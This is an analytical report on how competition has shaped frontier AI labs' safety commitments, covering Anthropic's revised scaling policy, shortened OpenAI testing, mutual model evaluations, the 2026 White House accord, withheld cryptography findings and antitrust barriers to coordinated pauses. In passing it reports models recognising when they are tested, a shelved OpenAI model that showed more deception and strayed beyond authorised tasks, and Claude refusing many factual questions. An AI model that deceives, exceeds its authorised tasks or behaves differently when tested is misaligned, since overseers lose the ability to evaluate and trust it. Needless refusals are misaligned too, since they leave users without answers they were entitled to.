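Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had included an exception based on competitors' actions from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

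The idea of such exceptions is as old as the frameworks. The evaluator METR recommended one in its first article about them, in 2023, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky had helped develop the frameworks and later joined Anthropic. The exceptions therefore show that labs expected competition to limit what they could promise. They are weaker evidence that growing competition eroded promises that were once unconditional.

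### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrow the company's ability to protect them.

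Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the more demanding future ones, such as protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

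In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for action by others.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. The think tank RAND had described the strictest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

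Other statements emphasized competition more. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

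Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different account. He had pushed for it for about a year, mainly to fix design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without a pause of perhaps years or something with much the same effect. The old policy also put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because declaring a threshold crossed would have had such serious consequences.

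He also writes that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry would reliably do the same, but he does not find that plausible. The safeguards were difficult to build in any case, and competition made it harder to take the time they needed.

#### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors. "Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could greatly speed up AI research.

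| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
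| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's promise about a lead will rarely apply, because leads are short and the company would need clear evidence about models that its rivals keep secret. Its promise to match careful rivals suits an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

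But the safeguards a lab starts with also matter. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Two labs following the old rule would both keep strong safeguards, but under the new rule each could wait for the other, and neither would strengthen its safeguards even if both wanted to.

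#### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. Karnofsky had already answered this criticism by arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

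Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think it is better for Anthropic to admit limits than to keep a promise it would not follow. They also value the new reports on overall risk, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. They worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other labs will use the change as an excuse. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because ways of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities (Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026)).

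Anthropic changed the policy openly and before the stricter requirements applied, so "broken" is probably too strong. But the change affects rivals much as a broken commitment would. A lab deciding whether to hold back needs to know what Anthropic will do when restraint becomes difficult, and it can learn little about that from a pledge that Anthropic can withdraw shortly beforehand.

Anthropic later softened its position, clarifying in April 2026 that it might pause even when none of the three promises required it to. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

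### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to test some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI revised its risk framework shortly after these reports.

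OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Automated tests can be quicker without being worse, but Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested. Experts therefore have more to investigate, and a few days may not be enough.

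Labs have also published safety documentation late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published a safety report weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. Each company relied on a term it defined itself, "experimental" for Google and "frontier" for OpenAI. Neither case shows that a rival's release caused the delay or omission, but a lab in a hurry can use such terms to release a model before documenting its safety.

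### Restraint that cost something

Labs have also kept promises when this was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that can block legitimate users by mistake, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He was unsure whether the effort was worthwhile, but he believed that Anthropic would not have protected its models so well without something like its safety policy. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological weapons.

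There is some evidence of a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies later built similar filters. But governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause.

#### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of models with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Critical capability means roughly that a model can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause, covering only internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security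 requirements.

The partial pause may have complied with the rule, since OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was definitely at the Critical level, and the new requirements might count as the missing safeguards. But OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the partial pause related to the instruction to halt. The rule had seemed to require a complete stop, but it left OpenAI considerable discretion the first time it mattered.

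The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI gave up a planned release despite close competition, and released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers would have disliked a deceptive model, so OpenAI also had some commercial reason to withhold it.

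#### A military contract and a hacking test

Anthropic took a larger commercial risk in February 2026, when it refused to give the US government unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, as Desmarais reported. The episode had elements of a race to the bottom, because a rival took the business Anthropic had refused, and of a race to the top, because some customers rewarded the refusal.

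The Chinese lab Moonshot gave up some capability to limit misuse. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and did little to make the new model harmless. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led other open-weight models in an independent ranking in December.

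#### Anthropic's delay and its critics

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its abandoned pledge to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that supporters ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

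The economic models show that racing while asking for limits does not prove that Anthropic is insincere. But Anthropic partly concedes the separate criticism that it is not safe, because it says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of very advanced AI.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The timing does not show whether the criticism played a part.

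The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments during the delay, and its rivals can continue at full speed. The delay shows that a lab can slow down without waiting for others, which Anthropic had declined to promise nine months earlier. But it is too short to show whether a lab would accept a pause that made it lose its competitive position.

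### Whether rivalry caused the changes

If rivalry led a lab to change a safety commitment, the lab might be expected to cite competitors as a reason, make the change soon after a rival's move, and reverse it when rivals became more careful. A change caused by a new view of risk or politics should produce different evidence.

| Change | Reference to rivals | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
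| OpenAI leaves the charter clause out of its 2026 principles | None | Conversion to a for-profit company |
| OpenAI adds its clause on careless rivals, April 2025 | Explicit | Such exceptions had been recommended since 2023 |
| OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework, April 2025 | None | The harms did not fit its definition of severe risk |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | None | A revised view of who might steal a model |
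| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Explicit | Unclear thresholds, politics and impractical requirements |

The wording supports rivalry as an explanation in two of the five cases. It is imperfect evidence even in those two, because a company that finds a promise too expensive to keep may prefer to blame its competitors.

The timing of these changes gives less support to the view that competition caused them. Anthropic did not point to a particular rival's release when it dropped its pledge, and Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change a year earlier. Anthropic changed its security standard in the same month that it activated the safeguards that included it. This suggests that the approaching burden of compliance mattered, although Anthropic's stated reason was that theft by a few employees would add little to the risks that the standard addressed.

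The political climate changed for all the American labs at once, so comparing them does not settle whether growing competition or weaker government pressure led them to loosen their promises. Either would lead several labs to do so in the same period.

In the autumn of 2026, competition among the labs remained intense, but a serious accident, pressure from staff and renewed political interest gave them more reason to be careful. OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed one. This suggests that labs respond to accidents and outside pressure even when competition does not ease. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models had also become more dangerous, which could have made the labs more careful without any outside pressure.

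On this evidence, competition was probably one cause of Anthropic's decision and of the clauses about careless rivals, but it is a less certain explanation for the other changes. Anthropic's new promises could provide a better test. If its rivals demonstrably contained the risks of their most capable models and Anthropic did not match them, competition could not have been its main reason for doing less.

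### Promises that have become law

Three American states have made some voluntary practices legal requirements. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

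These duties give large American labs common rules for disclosure, reporting and, in Illinois, audits. A competitor's carelessness does not excuse a lab from them. But labs still write most of the content of their frameworks, and California's law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Labs can also keep their more ambitious promises in a different document from the one that covers legal requirements. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate compliance documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the California law and a European code, and said that its older framework would continue to cover internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Those practices may be easier to abandon than the ones in the legal document.

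Another gap is in which models the laws cover. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, which suggests that some of the most capable models may be exempt from the duties that apply to individual models.

The fines are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity or a court order may deter a lab more than the fine. None of the duties described here, such as publishing a framework, reporting accidents and passing an audit, limits how fast a lab may develop AI.

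## What rival labs have done together on safety

Rival labs have warned each other about dangers, tested each other's models, signed common commitments and jointly withheld dangerous discoveries. They have not announced any agreement to limit how fast any of them may develop AI. The nearest thing to a joint slowdown is a US government request, reported in December 2026 and disputed since, that OpenAI and Anthropic pause one narrow line of research.

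### Sharing warnings

Labs share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists those four as members along with Amazon and Meta. The list does not include xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, or any Chinese developer.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that could be dangerous. Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works. Sharing is voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether any lab changed a model as a result.

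A lab gives up more by warning a rival about a dangerous capability than about a way round safeguards, because the rival learns what a model can be made to do. The Forum's other main project, a fund for independent safety research, started with about $10 million, less than Anthropic spent on compute every two and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Joint public warnings require even less of the labs. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Other organisations, such as hospitals and water plants, would have to do much of the work the companies called for.

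### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Each lab relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have interfered with the tests.

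Each lab published some results unflattering to its own models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy and so made few false claims, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

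The exercise took some staff time at each lab and caused both some embarrassment. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the models were already public, so the exercise could not delay a release and revealed little about how far either lab had got with its next model. Neither lab promised the other that it would fix the faults.

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. The dispute still points to a difficulty with mutual testing, because the access a safety tester needs can also help a competitor study the product.

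### Common commitments from 2023 to 2026

Groups of AI companies have made three main sets of joint promises to governments.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promises | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights | Publish a safety framework and keep risks below thresholds that each company sets | Internal controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight |
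| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | An auditor that each company hires |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the first set of commitments, using what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies scoring zero. Some of them may have had good security they chose not to describe, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. But a rival deciding whether to trust these companies would have had the same limited information.

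The Seoul commitments required each company to publish its framework by February 2025. Most signatories eventually did so, but xAI had only a draft by the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report. Google said it was keeping them, and the signatories had not given anyone the authority to settle such disputes.

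#### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Unlike the Forum, the accord covers all the main American frontier labs.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Federal legislation might follow, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit the speed of development, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

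The original text also set no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies accepted the following deadlines after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December.

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models |
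| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

These dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it promised, but they are little help in judging how well. A company could hire an undemanding auditor, adopt weak internal standards and still meet every deadline. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

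Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the problem is real, because an auditor that a lab chooses and pays has a reason to keep the lab happy.

Hiring an auditor under the accord changes less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which soon had outside evaluators anyway, than for a lab that has never let outsiders examine its work. The accord may do the most good at such a lab. In most race models, the least careful lab sets the pace for the others, so raising its standards helps even if the more careful labs change nothing.

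### Evaluators inside two labs

Anthropic and OpenAI separately gave outside evaluators continuing access in the autumn of 2026, but one evaluator, METR, works at both. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
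| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the lab can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds and depends on the lab for access. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

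An evaluator that works at two rival labs could solve part of the trust problem in an assurance game. METR could tell each lab whether the other was keeping a promise without revealing how the other trains its models. Neither lab has yet promised the other anything about its pace of development, and the arrangements do not cover Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX.

If the labs did make such a promise, their right to redact would matter a great deal. Each lab would want to know how much compute its rival was spending on capability research, and labs are likely to consider that figure confidential. Delays matter less, since in Fudenberg and Koh's example labs could tolerate months or years of delay in seeing each other's models unless they only barely preferred pacing to racing.

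Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. OpenAI announced its four agreements about six weeks after news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The dismissals may have made other staff less open with evaluators than the contracts allow.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their discoveries

On 5 December 2026 the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum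 standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

Anthropic had been more open with earlier results. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. At the end of November the company published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the type of mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. It had first shown the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Anthropic seems to have withheld the later findings because they concerned cryptography that people rely on now.

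Several features made this an easy case for cooperation:

- **Both labs would be harmed by publication.** They use the same internet as everyone else, and each would share the blame if criminals used a method it had published. They are moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.
- **Silence cost them little business.** Neither could openly sell a way to break encryption. They mainly gave up scientific credit.
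- **Neither had a secret lead to protect from the other.** Both had already found weaknesses, though they have not disclosed whether these were the same ones or whether they compared methods.
- **A breach would be obvious.** If one lab published its method, the other would know the same day.

Slowing down has almost none of these features. A lab that pauses can lose customers and staff, and a rival that secretly continues may go unnoticed for months. The cryptography statement shows that two fierce competitors can act together when their interests coincide, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a limit that could harm their business.

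A drawback of their silence is that outside cryptographers cannot check the assurance that the threat is not immediate. Attackers can also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, though not where.

#### What the government did

The US government was involved well before the joint statement. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. These private talks had been going on since the summer.

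On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call in a joint statement the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The warnings confused even security experts, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Three days later the administration, Anthropic and OpenAI issued coordinated statements to calm people down, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The two labs had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

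The labs could not easily compare their discoveries on their own, but each could report its discovery to government officials without revealing it to a competitor, and the officials could then see that the two were similar. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also linked the labs' conduct to the accord, in which he said they had committed to act responsibly. But nothing public suggests that the accord required them to withhold the findings, and they had been talking to the government for months before they signed it.

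Accounts differ on whether the government also asked the labs to stop this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both labs to halt the work and confine any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei likewise reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause, but found it unclear whether all of them did. The NSA pushed back against these reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

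Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They argued that testing models for these abilities gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Labs often make the same argument against slowing AI development in general.

### Whether any agreement limits the pace

The Seoul commitments come closest to setting a common limit. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, so the promise does not hold rivals to the same pace. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is also in tension with that promise.

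To limit development jointly, labs would need to agree on what triggers the limit. Felstead lists, as one way for labs to collaborate, an agreement to pause development when a model breaches certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett (2023) worked out such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and the other developers are told. They pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after putting adequate precautions in place.

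If the reports about the NSA's request are right, the cryptography episode followed the first steps of this scheme. Labs found a dangerous capability and reported it, and the NSA asked them to stop related work. But the request came from a government and covered a small field with little commercial value. Labs that wanted to arrange something similar among themselves would also have to consider competition law.

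The government may already be slowing some releases. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A lab can still use a model that is held back to develop the next one internally, so these reviews may delay customers' access more than research. The reviews could also change which lab is ahead if the government does not hold every lab to the same standard.

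### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

There is some evidence that cooperation that demands little of the labs makes further cooperation easier. In 2023 companies promised the White House that they would create or join a forum for sharing information, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum within a week. Anthropic and OpenAI, both founding members, later tested each other's models, gave METR access, published their loss curves within two weeks of each other and issued the cryptography statement. People who have worked together on one problem know whom to call about the next, and a lab that keeps a promise gives its rivals some reason to expect it to keep others.

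But these two labs may cooperate more because they worry more about AI, in which case the early steps did not cause the later ones. SpaceX's experience gives another reason to doubt that they did. Its AI unit was not in the Forum in 2025, yet the company accepted outside audits in 2026, apparently because the White House wanted an agreement. Most of the more demanding steps, including the accord and the embedded evaluators, also came after a serious accident at OpenAI in July 2026.

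Cooperation that requires little of labs can also take the place of stronger measures. The companies that made the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. Three years later, the federal government negotiated another voluntary agreement. Labs can cite a signed agreement when legislators propose binding limits, and politicians can use it to claim progress without deciding how much to slow AI development. Such agreements have not prevented all stricter rules, since California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

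Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a small step produces something that a larger step needs. An open letter produces almost nothing like that. Embedded evaluators and audits could give labs the information they would need to trust each other in an assurance game, especially if the same evaluator took the same measurements at every lab. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, that information would help only if someone could also punish a lab that broke its word, and none of the joint commitments gives anyone that power.

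## Whether competition law prevents safety agreements

When Amodei called for labs to jointly limit the pace of AI, he also asked for an exemption from the usual ban on such agreements between competitors. American antitrust law leaves rivals fairly free to cooperate on safety, but an agreement to slow down is much riskier because competitors who jointly hold back their products look like a cartel.

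### Agreements that are illegal in themselves

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade in some way, so courts interpret the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They use two main tests to identify them.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the companies cannot defend it by showing that they meant well or did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

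Both tests apply only if there is an agreement. A lab that slows down on its own does not break section 1, even if it hopes that its rivals will follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need more than similar behavior by companies and a bare assertion that they conspired to proceed with a case.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce these rules, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. A sympathetic administration could not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and they can collect three times their losses. If customers proved that an illegal pause had cost them $1 billion, the labs would owe them $3 billion.

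### Why a joint slowdown is the most exposed

| Form of coordination | Likely test | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason | Labs also reveal prices, release dates or product plans |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason | Access to unreleased models reveals a rival's plans |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | The standard shuts out competitors or discourages labs from exceeding it |
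| Joint limits on releases or training | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement itself restricts output |

Of the ways labs can cooperate on safety, sharing findings carries the least risk under competition law, because a lab can warn its rivals about a flaw without discussing anything commercial. Joint testing is also fairly low-risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though ordinary commercial secrecy would explain it just as well.

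An agreement between labs can break competition law even if its purpose is safety. Felstead gives the example of two labs that agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that they can afford safety research. A court could condemn that as price fixing without considering what the labs did with the money.

For an agreement on pace, the legal risk depends on the design. Felstead compares four versions of the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

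- **Voluntary pauses.** Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
- **A contract between the labs.** They promise each other to stop certain work when a model fails a test. A court could treat this as an output restriction and find it illegal per se.
- **A shared auditor.** Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor and pauses if its own model or a rival's fails. This still works like a joint restriction, but independent and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.
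- **A legal requirement.** Labs that pause because a law makes them do so are not conspiring.

METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the labs agreed that each would pause if the other failed a test, the arrangement would be close to the shared-auditor design.

Competition law discourages the features that would make labs trust an agreement to slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A voluntary pause avoids this problem but gives rivals little assurance that it will last.

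Labs might lose even if a court judged their agreement under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs would face the same objection if they relied on the race models, which imply that competition itself makes AI dangerous. They would have a stronger case if they argued that their agreement improved competition, for instance by giving customers products they could trust.

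Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different, since most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of any lab. Courts have also declined to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements and to industries such as sport, where rivals must agree on rules to have a product. But no lab can be confident that a court would extend this reasoning to a pause.

### What two groups of carmakers did

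Regulators have accused companies of using technical cooperation to delay improvements the public needed. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had presented their joint work, which included sharing patents without royalties, as an effort to reduce smog. The government alleged that they had used it since 1953 to avoid competing to develop and install the equipment.

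According to the government, the carmakers agreed to introduce pollution-control devices only on dates that suited all of them. They told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers found they could have their own ready for 1966. They settled the case later in 1969, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted a ban on such agreements.

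The European Commission brought a similar case half a century later. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The companies' cars sprayed a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank allowed more thorough cleaning between refills. From 2009 to 2014 the companies coordinated the size of their tanks and assured each other that none would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

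The carmakers held back a safety technology, whereas labs would hold back capabilities to give safety research time to catch up. This difference is important, but a regulator may find it hard to verify because some AI research improves both safety and capabilities, and a delayed model may be safer than the one customers already use. Labs could also agree on weak safeguards and present them as a common standard.

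The German case suggests a distinction between agreeing on a minimum level of safety and also agreeing not to exceed it. Labs that agree only on a minimum can still compete for customers and staff by doing more, but a maximum ends that competition. The Commission told the carmakers that they could cooperate in some ways, such as by standardising the AdBlue filler neck and discussing the fluid's quality.

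### The position in the European Union

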